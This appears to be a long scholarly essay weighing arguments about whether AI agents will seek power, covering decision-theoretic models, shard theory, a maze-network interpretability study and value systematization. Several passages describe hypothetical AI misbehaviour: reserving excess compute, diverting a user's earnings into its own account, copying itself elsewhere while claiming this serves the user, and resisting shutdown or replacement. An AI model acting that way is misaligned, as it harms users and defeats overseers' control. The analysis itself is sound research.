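A reader commenting on an online draft of Gallow's paper, titled *Instrumental Convergence?*, objected that none of its models contains acts like those on Bostrom's list. The reader argued that the even-odds result compares whole plans, while instrumental convergence concerns how plans begin. In the reader's own model, a thousand numbers describe the world, and the agent has a million steps to change them. It can normally change a number by 0.01 per step, but if it spends its first step improving its technology, it can change one by 0.1 per step after that. Given any two complete plans, each might be equally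 likely to be the better one, but almost all the best plans start by improving technology.

Gallow replied that two of the biases he had identified would oppose each other in such a case. More plans begin with the power-seeking step, but those plans may leave more to chance, and he had no idea which effect would be larger. The reader then proposed removing both effects by making the environment fully predictable and keeping the number of available acts the same.

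In a smaller example, a dial stands at 0 and Sia has three moves. On the first move, it can turn the dial up by 1, turn it down by 1, or fit a gear. On each of the other two, it turns the dial up or down, by 10 if the gear is fitted and by 1 if not. There are twelve plans, four for each first move. If the values of the twelve resulting worlds are drawn independently from the same distribution, each first move leads to the best world a third of the time, so fitting the gear has no advantage.

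Suppose that Sia wants the dial either as high as possible or as low as possible, and that we think these are equally likely. Sia can move the dial by at most 3 without the gear and by at most 20 with it, so it will fit the gear whichever it wants. Yet for any two plans that end in different positions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one, because it is as likely to want the dial high as low. Even odds between whole plans are therefore compatible with certainty that Sia will start by fitting the gear.

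The two cases differ in Gallow's third condition, that the value of one world is no evidence about the value of any other. Several readers objected that an agent should value similar worlds similarly. Gallow had told another critic that he chose the most natural distribution he could think of, and had asked for a better one. One suggestion was a random function that varies smoothly, so that neighbouring worlds get similar values. Another reader thought every choice arbitrary except the distribution of goals that real training methods produce.

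The critics are right that independence is a poor model of most motives. An agent that wants letters answered will value thousands of possible worlds because the letters are answered in them. But assuming smoothness instead doesn't fully restore the prediction that agents will pursue useful means. If Sia wants the dial to stand at 3, it can set the dial there without the gear, and fitting the gear would make it miss 3. The gear is useful only to agents that want something they can't achieve with their present means, and we can't tell how common those agents are without knowing something about what agents want.

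### Scruples and other motives

Thorstad uses himself as an example of how an agent's goals can conflict. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He admits that he may bend these scruples from time to time, but he won't abandon them for a large gain, however useful. To predict that a machine will seize power, we would have to show both that power would be useful to it and that it cares very little about what it would destroy to get it.

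Thorstad's other motives keep him from robbing a bank because they count against robbery in particular, not because there are many of them. If an office assistant wants prompt letters, full cupboards and a tidy calendar, controlling the firm's budget would serve all three aims. If it also wants to leave the staff in peace, it has a reason not to take over the budget. Having many drives therefore restrains an agent only if some of them count against the means that would serve the others, and are strong enough to prevail.

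Thorstad mainly argues against the stronger claim behind his premise-shifting objection, that agents are likely to pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He calls this "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit" and points out that it goes much further than the ordinary pursuit claim. Most people seek some money, but far fewer would seriously harm others to get it, and hardly anyone seeks control of the world. People would probably fail if they tried, but most also find the prospect unappealing.

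A common argument for the stronger claim is that developers will build misaligned systems, meaning ones whose goals are undesirable from a human point of view. Thorstad replies that a system that valued tea-drinking slightly too much would be misaligned by this definition. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to give far too little weight to people's loss of power, or value something so much that the gains within its reach outweighed that loss. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a machine that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to run more trials. When Thorstad put this idea to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, the model's output rejected the plan and described the aim as saving lives without creating unnecessary harm.

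That exchange suggests that a language model can recognise considerations its instructions leave out. It is much weaker evidence of how the model would act during a long task, since a model can give the right answer about a scruple without acting on it. Thorstad's argument also does not rule out modest power-seeking. An agent that behaved like a salaried employee would still pursue money, which would confirm the pursuit claim in its ordinary form.

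### Promoting a goal

Whether resources help with a goal depends on what we compare them with. Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, starts from the widely held view that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something exactly when doing it promotes one of its goals. On one account, an act promotes a goal if it raises the chance of success above some baseline, but philosophers have had trouble choosing the baseline. If the baseline is the chance of success when the agent does nothing, then doing nothing can never promote a goal. But a job applicant who will be hired only if he does nothing further does promote his goal by doing nothing.

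Sharadin's solution is to compare acts in pairs. Gathering extreme resources *rather than* doing something else promotes a goal if it makes success more likely than the other act would. Gathering extreme resources rather than none promotes almost any goal. But this is alarming only if the agent has no third option. Similarly, a man has reason to cook and eat people rather than eat poison, but we needn't fear him merely because of that, since he can eat other food.

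Sharadin rejects the claim that would be alarming, that extreme resources help more than moderate ones with almost every goal. For example, a million dollars makes him no more likely to succeed in buying a stick of gum than one dollar does, and it makes him less likely to succeed if he wants to belong to the middle class.

Sharadin also considers an account on which an act promotes a goal by making the world match the goal more closely. If an agent's goal is to count every grain of sand, each grain it counts brings the world closer to that goal, but owning vast resources doesn't. On its own, this account is a weak objection to instrumental convergence, because it also implies that walking to the beach doesn't promote the goal. Sharadin notes that its supporters usually combine it with the account based on probability.

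Open-ended goals, such as calculating the digits of pi, are a harder case for Gallow because an agent with more computers can always calculate more digits. He answers that nobody has shown that most possible goals are open-ended. He also distinguishes having resources from pursuing them. He would happily have many millions of dollars but would rather not pursue them, and trying to get extreme resources is harder and can fail in worse ways than trying to get moderate ones. Some defenders of the claim that a superintelligence would pursue useful means expect it to face much lower costs than people do. Gallow objects that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so this expectation already assumes something about the superintelligence's desires.

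Sharadin's distinction undermines the idea that an agent will always try to get as many resources as possible at once, but it is less effective against gradual accumulation. An agent with an open-ended goal could choose moderate resources every year, use them to make the next year's gains easier, and end up with extreme resources without ever choosing the riskier course.

### Power as a range of lotteries

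Tarsney reads Gallow and Thorstad as showing that the pursuit claim lacks support, not that it is false, and he tries to supply that support. In his model, an agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events until it reaches a final outcome. Each strategy the agent could follow from a given point produces a lottery, which assigns a probability to each outcome. The agent has more power at that point if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries.

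Tarsney draws the agent's utility function at random from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, excludes no region of possible utilities and gives complete indifference a probability of zero. Unlike Gallow, he doesn't assume that the values of different outcomes are independent. But because he treats all outcomes alike, his model still can't represent two outcomes as more similar to each other than to a third.

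A ranking of positions by power can then be convergent to three degrees. It is weakly convergent if a random agent is always at least as likely to choose the position that ranks at least as high. It is strictly convergent if the agent is always more likely to choose the higher position, and absolutely convergent if it does so with a probability of 1. Tarsney considers four ways of saying that one position gives more power than another:

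| Relation | What the more powerful position offers | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | All the other position's lotteries and at least one more | Strict |
| Interiority | All the other's lotteries, with room to improve on them in every direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | The same as inclusion, after we swap the labels of some outcomes | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | The same as interiority, after we swap the labels of some outcomes | Strict |

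Survival is an example of inclusion. A dead agent has only one lottery left, and a living agent could roughly reproduce it by doing nothing. Free information works similarly, because an agent can ignore what it learns and act as it would have anyway. All-purpose resources such as money or energy come closer to interiority, since they may improve an agent's chances whatever it wants. Under interiority, the larger set contains a lottery slightly better than the agent's favorite in the smaller set, with a little probability moved from a worse outcome to a better one. An agent would therefore accept some small risk to reach the larger set.

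Gallow objected that if power means the ability to pursue one's ends without incurring costs, it is useful only in the trivial sense that free birthday candles are useful. Tarsney concedes that his results for inclusion and interiority are elementary, and that real choices rarely meet their conditions because almost every act rules out some possibility that another would have left open.

Swapping labels allows more comparisons but can weaken the prediction. Suppose that going up gives an agent chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 of outcomes 1, 2 and 3, while going down lets it choose between the lotteries (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) over the same outcomes. If we swap the labels of outcomes 1 and 2, the lottery from going up matches the first of the two from going down, so going down gives more power by permuted inclusion. But the agent will go up if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 and down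 if it has the opposite preference, so the extra lottery makes neither choice more likely.

### Why no complete ranking works

All four relations leave many pairs of positions unranked. Tarsney proves that this is unavoidable, because no ranking that covers every pair can be even weakly convergent. His proof works for three or more outcomes, and with four it goes as follows.

An agent faces four possible outcomes and must choose between two positions. In the first, it can remove any one outcome and then face the other three, each with probability 1/3. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. Consider an agent that is easy to please, giving one outcome a utility of 0 and the other three a utility of 1. In the first position, it removes the bad outcome and gets an expected utility of 1. In the second, the best it can do is raise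 the probability of a good outcome, which leaves a 1/6 chance of the bad one and an expected utility of 5/6, so it chooses the first position.

An agent that is hard to please gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the rest a utility of 0. Its expected utility is at most 1/3 in the first position and is 1/2 in the second, so it chooses the second.

A random agent will almost certainly choose the first position if nearly all the agents we might meet are easy to please, and the second if nearly all are hard to please. Tarsney's conditions allow both distributions, so whichever position we rank higher, the ranking fails under one of the distributions. Ranking the positions equal also fails, because a random agent would then have to be equally likely to choose either. Yet the positions are equal on one natural measure, with both scoring about 0.65 when we take every possible set of outcomes, find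 the highest probability that the agent could give it, and average the results.

The proof shows that different agents want different kinds of power. An agent whose drives are mostly satisfied resembles the one that is easy to please, and would value protection against a few bad outcomes more than the ability to secure one particular outcome. If an agent's preferences are indeterminate, and some completions of them would make it easy to please and others hard to please, no fact settles which position it prefers. We couldn't predict its choice even if we knew its preferences completely.

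Scruples like those Thorstad describes also limit the results. Tarsney accepts that an agent may have an intrinsic aversion to seeking power, and that no goal could then be absolutely convergent. He suggests that weaker tendencies might survive, because if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, an attraction to power is as likely as an aversion to it. This reasoning no longer holds once we learn that training favours one over the other.

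### Nearly absolute power

One person can have power in Tarsney's sense without reducing anyone else's. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept any toppings another suggested, each has absolute power over the order. Once they want different toppings and refuse to defer, one person's control limits another's.

Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An expected-utility maximiser can do no better, because it can choose the outcome it likes best. The gaps in the ranking therefore matter much less when absolute power is available. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, since a small change in the available lotteries changes expected utility only slightly.

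Suppose an agent could give any one of the four outcomes a probability of 97 per cent, leaving 1 per cent for each of the others. For the agent that is hard to please, this is worth 0.97, almost twice the value of the better of its two earlier positions. To gain this ability, it would accept a risk of up to about 48 per cent of ending up with an outcome it values at 0. The agent that is easy to please would decline, because the ability would get it only 0.99 and it can already get 1 by removing the outcome it dislikes.

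Tarsney makes the same exception for agents whose prospects are already very good, and for those that would have to give up a great deal to gain power. He expects most other maximisers to find nearly absolute power tempting if they have a good chance of getting it. He is much less confident about a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people can't hope for such control, and seeking power is risky and often means giving up a quiet private life.

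## The case that learned motives are many and bound to context

Gallow and Tarsney both give their agents one utility function that governs every choice. Shard theory starts from how training builds motives, and its supporters conclude that a trained agent usually has no such function. Alexander Turner developed the theory with Quintin Pope, at first to explain how people acquire their values.

### How reward makes a shard

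Turner and Pope make three assumptions about the brain. Most of the cortex starts with roughly random connections, so genes can't specify a particular value such as loyalty to a friend. The brain constantly learns to predict what it will sense next, which gradually gives it a model of the world. Simple inborn circuits produce reward, for example when a hungry baby tastes sugar, and the reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it.

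Their main example is a baby with a pouch of apple juice. She happens to pick it up and sip, the sugar triggers a reward, and the computations that moved her arm become more likely to run again in similar situations. At this stage she has only a reflex to reach for any pouch in the middle of her view. Later, her model of the room includes things she can't see. One day she turns round, sees some juice, and reaches for it by reflex. The reward now also strengthens turning round when she thinks there is juice behind her. After many such episodes she can plan several steps towards a drink. Her juice shard is the collection of these influences, which grew out of similar rewards.

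Reward strengthens only the computations that took part in a decision. The baby's decisions involved the idea of juice, not the idea of reward, so on this account she comes to want juice. As an adult she would refuse a wire that stimulated the sugar circuit directly, because she would foresee drinking less juice as a result. LawrenceC, who condensed the theory into nine theses, thinks training can push an agent further towards reward itself than the theory implies. As the training tasks become more varied, fewer imperfect substitutes for reward succeed on all of them, and the most successful agents may be those that aim at something very close to reward. Such an agent would have a more unified goal than shard theory predicts.

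A shard affects choices most strongly in situations like those in which reward strengthened it. "Situation" here means the inputs that reach the relevant circuits, so thinking about juice may be enough to activate a shard for juice. Turner and Pope use this to explain why many people would ruin their shoes to save a drowning child in front of them but wouldn't donate the price of the shoes to save a child far away. Most of the helping that brought them reward took place face to face. Turner and Pope also discuss shoppers who avoid the sweets aisle. An agent with one fixed utility function would either buy sweets or not, and would have no reason to avoid seeing them. If a person's concern for health affects her planning, she can stay out of the situation that would activate the craving.

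Several shards may be active at once. Turner and Pope suppose that a planner considers possible plans, and that each active shard makes a plan more or less likely depending on the outcome the world model predicts. They call this bidding, although they think most shards are no more like agents than a thermostat. A baby who keeps turning back and forth between juice and a friendly adult gets neither, so learning tends to remove such dithering.

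The theory doesn't specify how much weight each bid carries or how the bids combine. LawrenceC offers a toy model in which each shard has a strength, and the agent follows a shard with probability proportional to the exponential of its strength. Suppose the baby's juice shard has a strength of 2 when the juice is in view, and her shard for the adult has a strength of 1. She then goes for the juice 73 per cent of the time. If someone covers the juice and the juice shard's strength drops to 0, she goes for it only 27 per cent of the time. If the juice is still just as easy to reach, a fixed rate of exchange between juice and company can't explain the change.

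LawrenceC's main complaint is that nobody has defined a shard precisely or given a procedure for finding one in an agent. This makes it easy to invent a shard to explain any behaviour after the fact. Turner and Pope had already pointed out in their original account that the theory rules out motives with no history of reward behind them. For example, it couldn't explain people being timid around tall sunflowers, and people don't behave that way. They also mention an experiment on pigeons whose results seem to conflict with their explanation of why people persist with failing projects.

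### A mouse with two destinations

Artificial networks allow a more direct test, because researchers can look inside them and change what they find. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a network that steers a mouse through mazes. Another team had trained it by rewarding it whenever the mouse reached a piece of cheese, which always lay in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. Mini and colleagues then put the cheese anywhere in the maze. The mouse sometimes went to the cheese, and sometimes ignored it and headed for the top right.

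Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes with a fork where the paths to the cheese and to the top-right corner divide. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these mazes, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4 per cent of the time. The mouse was more likely to go to the cheese when it was closer to the top-right corner, fewer steps from the fork, or closer to the fork in a straight line. The effect of straight-line distance is surprising, since the mouse has to walk round the walls. The researchers think that seeing cheese nearby activates the tendency to seek it, much as shard theory would predict.

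The evidence for the straight-line effect is fairly weak. A model that left out that distance was still right 81.7 per cent of the time. Mini and colleagues also compared thirteen networks, each trained with the cheese confined to a top-right block of a different size. Straight-line distance from the fork had the expected effect in nine of them, no effect in three and the opposite effect in one. The distance from the cheese to the corner had the expected effect in all thirteen, but this result is easier to reconcile with a single goal. A mouse with one utility function that rewarded both cheese and being near the corner, and penalised walking, would also go to the cheese in some mazes and not in others.

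A layer halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. Mini and colleagues found eleven that track the cheese. When they replaced the numbers in these channels with numbers from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of cases, compared with 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes.

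They could also steer the mouse towards a chosen place by raising just one of the 32,768 numbers in that layer, at the matching point in one channel. The mouse often went there and ignored the real cheese. This worked best near the route to the top right. It never worked as well as moving the cheese, which suggests that the network has other cheese-seeking circuits that the team didn't find.

To steer the mouse away from cheese, the researchers ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese, calculated the difference in the layer's numbers, and subtracted it at every step the mouse took. Over a hundred mazes, the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the fork fell from 81 to 3 per cent. But adding the difference had no effect, which would be odd if the difference represented how much the mouse wants cheese. It more likely represents the sight of cheese in a particular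 place. Subtracting it often had the same effect as removing the cheese, and a difference calculated in one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same position. The researchers had probably hidden the cheese from the mouse without changing its motives.

The study therefore shows that training can give a network more than one destination, and that the layout of the maze helps determine which one it pursues. It doesn't show that shards bid for plans. It also provides no direct evidence about power-seeking, because the mouse can't be switched off and has no resources to accumulate.

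It does, however, cast doubt on an assumption behind Krakovna and Kramar's shutdown result, that an agent learns one goal for which its behaviour in training was optimal. Going to the top right isn't such a goal, because a mouse that reached the top-right block still had to find the cheese inside it. Training still left the mouse with a tendency to go there, as well as a tendency to seek cheese.

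### What the account predicts about power

On this account, an agent will seek power in situations like those in which training rewarded it for gaining power. It will also seek power in situations that activate a shard capable of planning, if power would help with the plan. Suppose the office assistant often earned reward in training by asking for a larger printing budget before a big mailing. It will probably ask again before the next one, perhaps even when it has plenty of money. If nothing in training resembled being replaced, and none of its active shards plans that far ahead, it may do nothing to prevent its own replacement. We can't predict either behaviour just from the fact that money and survival are useful.

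Turner and Pope do derive something like Bostrom's goal-content integrity. Suppose a pill would make someone slightly more comfortable with murder. She can foresee what she might do after taking it, and her current shards make her averse to those futures, so she refuses. But shards can also conflict. Many people who fear spiders would be glad to lose the fear, and someone may like doughnuts without wanting to keep liking them. An agent like this protects the motives that its other motives support and may willingly give up the rest.

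One of LawrenceC's nine theses is much less reassuring. It holds that shards which pursue a goal strategically in every context, and which favour gaining power, will eventually control the agent by steering it away from situations that would activate rival shards. If a person's concern for health keeps her out of sweet shops, for example, her craving for sweets earns no further reward. In the toy model, if two shards start at strength 1 and only the strategic one grows, to 4, the agent's chance of following the other falls from 50 per cent to about 5 per cent. LawrenceC expects agents to become more coherent but isn't sure whether some shards will take over or the shards will merge. Either way, an agent's motives could be bound to context early in training and much less so later.

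### A taste for power itself

In 2024, Turner proposed another way for training to produce power-seeking. People will train AI systems to complete tasks reliably without supervision. Many of these tasks involve gaining some kind of power, such as money, computing time or access, so training will strengthen the computations that the systems use to gain it. Turner thought there was a decent chance that these computations would come to favour power for the system itself, not just for its user. Power would then be a final goal, even though the system had first gained it only as a means of completing tasks.

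In a mild case, a system might reserve slightly more computing time than it needs, bargain so hard that it loses business partners, or move a small part of its user's earnings into its own account. In a serious case, it might copy itself to other machines as a backup and say that this was the best way to serve the user. It wouldn't need a long-term plan, and it might care about people in other respects. Turner compares this with flattery. Training that rewards answers people approve of may also strengthen a tendency to agree with them, which then appears where nobody asked for it.

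He made two predictions, which he admitted were imprecise, and said that they should apply to systems built within three years:

- It will be easier to steer AI agents towards seeking power than towards other goals.
- They will seek power in situations unlike their training, in ways that don't seem to belong to any larger plan.

Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, replied that this was just ordinary instrumental behaviour. He thought that both predictions were already true of language models, and were to be expected of any flexible agent facing unpredictable demands. Buying spare computing time is like buying insurance. It is usually unnecessary, but an agent that never did it would fail whenever something went wrong. He also thought it didn't matter that the parts responsible might simply favour power. A muscle contracts because it receives a signal, not for any further purpose, but the movement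 is still a means to whatever the person is doing.

Turner answered that Branwen had misunderstood him. He meant that the agent as a whole would want power for its own sake, not that small parts of the system carry out a means chosen as part of some larger plan. Branwen said he couldn't follow this answer, and the exchange ended there.

The two views differ, although Turner's predictions don't distinguish between them. Suppose an agent regularly reserves spare computing time before an experiment. We convince it that this is its last experiment, that the spare time will be useless, and that every unused hour will lower its score. If it reserved the time only as a means, it should stop. If it acts from habit, it may continue as long as the situation looks familiar, but it won't make an effort to gain unfamiliar kinds of power. If it wants power for its own sake, it should accept the lower score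 and also take new opportunities to gain power. Making power useless to an agent therefore removes only the first of these motives. Turner wants training methods that look at a system's internal activity because a temporary interest in power for the user's sake and a lasting desire for power itself produce the same actions during training, so rewarding the actions may strengthen either.

Turner's proposal matters for agents without a settled final goal because it supports the pursuit claim without assuming that the agent reasons from ends to means. Gallow and Thorstad object that an agent need not pursue what is useful to it, but the agent Turner describes would pursue power whether or not it was useful. The proposal depends instead on how often training rewards gaining power, and on whether it also rewards restraint. An assistant that lost reward whenever it reserved more than it used might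 learn frugality.

### Many humanlike motives

Turner's argument is about the motives that training on tasks adds. Large language models may already have acquired a range of motives from pre-training, the first stage, in which they learn to predict enormous amounts of human writing. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes this point in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay. He describes an argument that training a model on a wide variety of tasks will inevitably lead it to seek power, either through an inherent tendency or by reasoning that power helps with each task. He objects that this assumes a model "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal", which isn't what Anthropic's researchers have found.

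Amodei thinks that pre-training gives a model many humanlike motives, or "personas", and that later training mostly selects among these rather than giving it a new goal. Later training can also teach the model how to carry out its tasks, so that it doesn't have to work out the means from the end alone.

Amodei still thinks that some of these models' odd behaviours will be persistent and destructive, and that greater capability will make them more dangerous. A model might imitate the rebellious machines of science fiction, or decide that it is playing a video game in which it has to eliminate everyone else. It might also have a power-hungry personality, like a person who enjoys the idea of being an evil mastermind more than anything the mastermind is trying to achieve. This resembles the taste for power that Turner describes, but it comes from stories rather than rewarded tasks.

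His critics said that he had misrepresented them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, quotes a reply by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading proponent of the view that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic. Yudkowsky says that he and others described a superintelligence that wants only paperclips to simplify the explanation, and that one that also wanted staples, or a hundred different things, would behave the same way. Mowshowitz adds that power helps with complicated sets of goals as well as simple ones, and that it is especially useful to an agent that doesn't yet know what its final goal will be. He thinks that even an agent guided by virtues or rules would see reasons to gain power.

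Yudkowsky is right that the number of goals doesn't matter by itself. The agent in his example values each paperclip at 2, each staple at 3 and each giant clock at 1,000, and adds up the values. That is a single utility function, like Omohundro's function for chess and checkers. But Amodei also denies that models pursue their goals "in a clean, consequentialist manner", and Yudkowsky's reply about the number of goals doesn't address this. If an agent's motives come and go with the situation, it has no fixed weights to use in such a sum.

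Another critic argued that a system with no tendency to seek power wouldn't be powerful enough for what its makers wanted, and that even if it were, somebody else could build a more powerful one that did seek power. A reader who defended Amodei replied with the example of a programming agent that understands that taking over the world would make it more certain to finish its program. The agent simply writes the program, because training shaped it to write code and not to maximise the probability that the code exists. The defender accepted that power-seeking systems might be more powerful, but regarded this as a separate argument about what people may be reckless enough to build. On this view, the programming agent would still be a counterexample to the claim that capable agents in general seek power.

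Mowshowitz answers more directly that psychological complexity is a way of coping with limited ability and will disappear as systems improve. He points out that experts tend to act close to optimally within their field. Amodei's evidence can't rule this out, since it comes from models less capable than the ones he is worried about. But the comparison with experts is weak support for Mowshowitz too, because a chess champion who plays with great consistency may still have as many conflicting motives as anyone else when the game is over.

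### Whether the theorems cover a shard-like agent

Turner and colleagues proved their results about optimal policies, so those results don't apply to an agent that reacts to cues. The later theorem of Turner and Tadepalli requires only a retargetable choice, meaning one that we can redirect by rearranging some parameter. In the earlier example, a robot is at a fork with a cherry on the left and an apple and a banana on the right. If the robot has learned to roll towards anything red, and only the cherry is red, it will go left however we assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to the fruits, because its decision doesn't depend on those utilities. Its choice therefore isn't retargetable, and the theorem gives no reason to expect the robot to keep more options open.

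We could instead vary, for example, how strongly each colour attracts the robot. Suppose the strengths are 3 for red, 2 for green and 1 for yellow, and the robot goes to the colour that attracts it most. Four of the six ways of rearranging these strengths send it right, as in the original example. But we are now counting the cues in front of the robot, not the outcomes it could reach. If a plain screen hides the apple and the banana, the robot will go left however the strengths are ordered, although the right path still leads to two fruits.

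Mini and colleagues call the goal representations in their maze network retargetable because changing one number could send the mouse somewhere else. This sense of the word is looser than the theorem's, which requires every setting that favours the smaller set of outcomes to have rearrangements that favour the larger one. The changes to the network worked much better for some squares than for others.

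Retargetability may still hold for the training process. If engineers had rewarded the robot for bananas instead of cherries, it would probably have learned to roll towards yellow things. The parameter is then the set of rewards, and the result is a trained robot. The maze networks offer a little support for this. Those trained with cheese only in the top-right corner square, or in the two-by-two block there, never sought cheese outside the top-right region, while the others did. However, all the networks were rewarded for cheese, so the comparison shows only that changing the training layout changed what they learned.

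If an agent never reaches a certain state in training, the reward for that state never affects the agent, and changing that reward would produce exactly the same agent. Krakovna and Kramar's argument depends on rearranging the rewards for such states. That makes sense if the agent has learned a goal that already ranks those states in some unknown way. A shard-like agent may have no such ranking, and what it does in a new situation will depend on which of its shards the situation activates.

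An experiment could test whether counting outcomes predicts what such agents do. Engineers would train sixty robots of the same design, ten for each way of assigning rewards of 10, 5 and 0 to cherries, apples and bananas. In training, the robots would meet the fruits one at a time and never at a fork in the path. Each robot would then come to a fork with a cherry visible on the left and watch someone put an apple and a banana behind a screen on the right.

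If the robots choose according to the outcomes they expect, the forty of the sixty that got their highest reward for the apple or the banana will go right. If they react only to what they can see, every robot that the cherry attracts at all will go left. The twenty that got no reward for cherries will have to guess, and if their guesses divide evenly, only ten of the sixty will go right. The screen is essential because, with all three fruits in view, forty robots would go right whichever way they choose.

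A result near forty would mean that changing the rewards redirects the robots' choices between outcomes, as the theorem requires, while a result near ten would mean that training had shaped their reactions without making the number of outcomes relevant. Shard theory allows for either result, since a baby who turns round for juice she can't see is responding to her model of the world, not only to what she sees. The more an agent's shards work through such a model, the better the theorems should predict its choices in situations that activate those shards. Engineers could test the prediction about shutdown in the same way, by replacing the cherry with a switch that temporarily turns the robot off and varying the reward for being off across robots during training.

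## Whether many drives merge into one goal

The power-seeking theorems may not cover an agent with many context-bound drives, but that matters only while the drives remain separate. LawrenceC expects agents to become more coherent over time, and Mowshowitz thinks psychological complexity will disappear as systems improve. If they are right, a system could start with scattered drives and end with one consistent goal, and the standard argument would then apply.

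An agent's many drives could merge into one goal in several ways. Training might remove conflicts between them, or the agent might replace its values with simpler ones when it reflects on them. The agent might also come to trade its drives off against each other at fixed rates, or become consistent because inconsistency wastes its resources.

### Training and reflection

Training tends to remove conflicts like the one that kept Turner and Pope's baby turning back and forth between juice and an adult. But a conflict lowers reward only when it makes the result worse. An office assistant that answers letters in the morning and cuts spending in the afternoon can do both well without deciding how much postage a letter is worth. Training can therefore stop a system from wavering in familiar situations but leave its drives separate.

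Reflection could go further and lead an agent to represent its earlier values as special cases of simpler values with a broader scope. The AI researcher Richard Ngo (2023) describes this process in *Value systematization*. His clearest example is utilitarianism. People who start with ordinary moral intuitions come to care mainly about maximising welfare, and they treat the intuitions as rough guides to it. Ngo compares this to how Newtonian mechanics became a special case of general relativity.

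The new value can be much broader in scope than the old ones. Ngo imagines an AI system that values curiosity, access to more tools and stockpiling resources, and comes to see these as instances of gaining power over the world. He expects a system's more acceptable values to restrain such tendencies at first, but those values may lose their influence later. For example, someone who values honesty for its own sake might become a utilitarian, decide that honesty is only a means, and start lying whenever it is useful.

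Ngo thinks systematization trades off simplicity against what he calls conservatism, or keeping the values one already has. Neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, but training also changes them gradually, which helps preserve what they have learned. He expects early human-level systems to be more conservative than people, because they are less limited by brain size and data. He also describes an opposite process, in which values become narrower. If a system that values resources in general is trained further in a setting where money is the only resource, it may end up valuing only money.

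One reader of Ngo's post objected that an agent has no reason to replace its values with simpler ones. If it cares about Alice and Bob, it may find it convenient to aim for a stronger economy, but it will still do so for their sake. Ngo replied that most values aren't defined well enough for this argument to apply. Someone may think it right to divert a runaway trolley with a lever and wrong to push a person in front of it, while also believing that using a lever is morally no different from using one's hands. Systematizing these views would give a clear answer but change some of them.

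Ngo's reply is most persuasive for agents with indeterminate preferences, since they still have preferences to settle. But settling them needn't produce a single simple value. Another reader suggested that people can resolve a conflict between two rules by adding an exception, and that chess players' rules become more detailed and gain exceptions as the players improve. In chess all the exceptions serve the aim of winning, but an agent with several aims could also refine its values this way, and reflection would then make them more definite without reducing their number.

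### Fixed terms of exchange

Ngo also considers bargaining among shards, and suggests that some coalitions might leave other shards with almost no power. The simplest lasting bargain would give each drive a fixed weight. The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem in 1955 that shows what such an arrangement requires. The theorem relates a society's preferences to those of its members, but we can apply it to an agent and its drives.

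Suppose that each drive ranks gambles in a way that satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so that it has a utility function of its own. Suppose also that the agent as a whole satisfies the axioms, and that it is indifferent between two gambles whenever all its drives are. Harsanyi's theorem then implies that the agent's utility is a weighted sum of the drives' utilities, apart from a constant:

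U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

If the agent also prefers one gamble to another whenever at least one drive prefers it and none prefers the other, all the weights can be positive. The utilities have to be added because expected utility is an average. The agent's utility for a coin toss must lie halfway between its utilities for the two results, and the same is true of each drive.

Other bargains break this rule. Suppose the assistant has one spare hour for either letters or the accounts. Each drive scores 1 if it gets the hour and 0 if it doesn't. If the scores are added with equal weights of 1, either use of the hour is worth 1, and so is a coin toss between them. But an agent that wants to be fair to both drives might multiply their expected scores, as in the mathematician John Nash's bargaining method. Giving the hour to either drive for certain then scores 1 × 0 = 0, while the toss scores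 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

This agent prefers the coin toss to either of its possible results, which no expected-utility maximiser can do. If its drives bargain again after the coin lands, the agent will prefer another toss to the result, and it would pay a small fee for each toss. It can avoid these repeated fees by sticking to the first result. Its drives can therefore share fairly without merging into one goal, as long as the agent keeps its agreements.

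The theorem assumes that the agent as a whole is consistent, so it describes what a unified agent would be like without showing that drives will unify. It also assumes that each drive can rank gambles, which a simple reflex to roll towards red things cannot do, and that all the drives use the same probabilities. Finally, it gives each drive the same weight in every situation that it has in any other, whereas a context-bound drive matters a lot in some situations and not at all in others.

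Even if drives merged into a weighted sum, the agent wouldn't necessarily want more power. If some finite amount fully satisfies each drive, some finite amount also satisfies the sum. If one drive counts against taking over the firm's budget, it still does so after the drives merge. Systematization is more worrying in this respect because it can replace several limited values with an unlimited one.

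An agent that acts on a weighted sum of its values could still lose some of them. The reader who mentioned Alice and Bob suggested that an agent might delete a value that the others always outweigh, since this wouldn't change any of its choices. A scruple that never affected a choice during training could disappear this way, and would then be missing in an unfamiliar situation where it would have changed what the agent did.

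### The cost of inconsistency

Omohundro's driver, whose circular preferences send him from city to city, illustrates a more general argument that capable agents will become consistent. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examines the argument in detail. Harris, in *Summary*, a short guide to Bales's paper, divides it into three claims:

1. AI systems will avoid exploitation, meaning trades that leave them with a guaranteed loss.
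2. They can avoid exploitation only by maximising expected utility.
3. We can predict what agents that maximise expected utility will do.

Bales concludes that the argument fails, but he thinks seeing how it fails helps us model advanced systems. There are reasons to doubt each of the claims.

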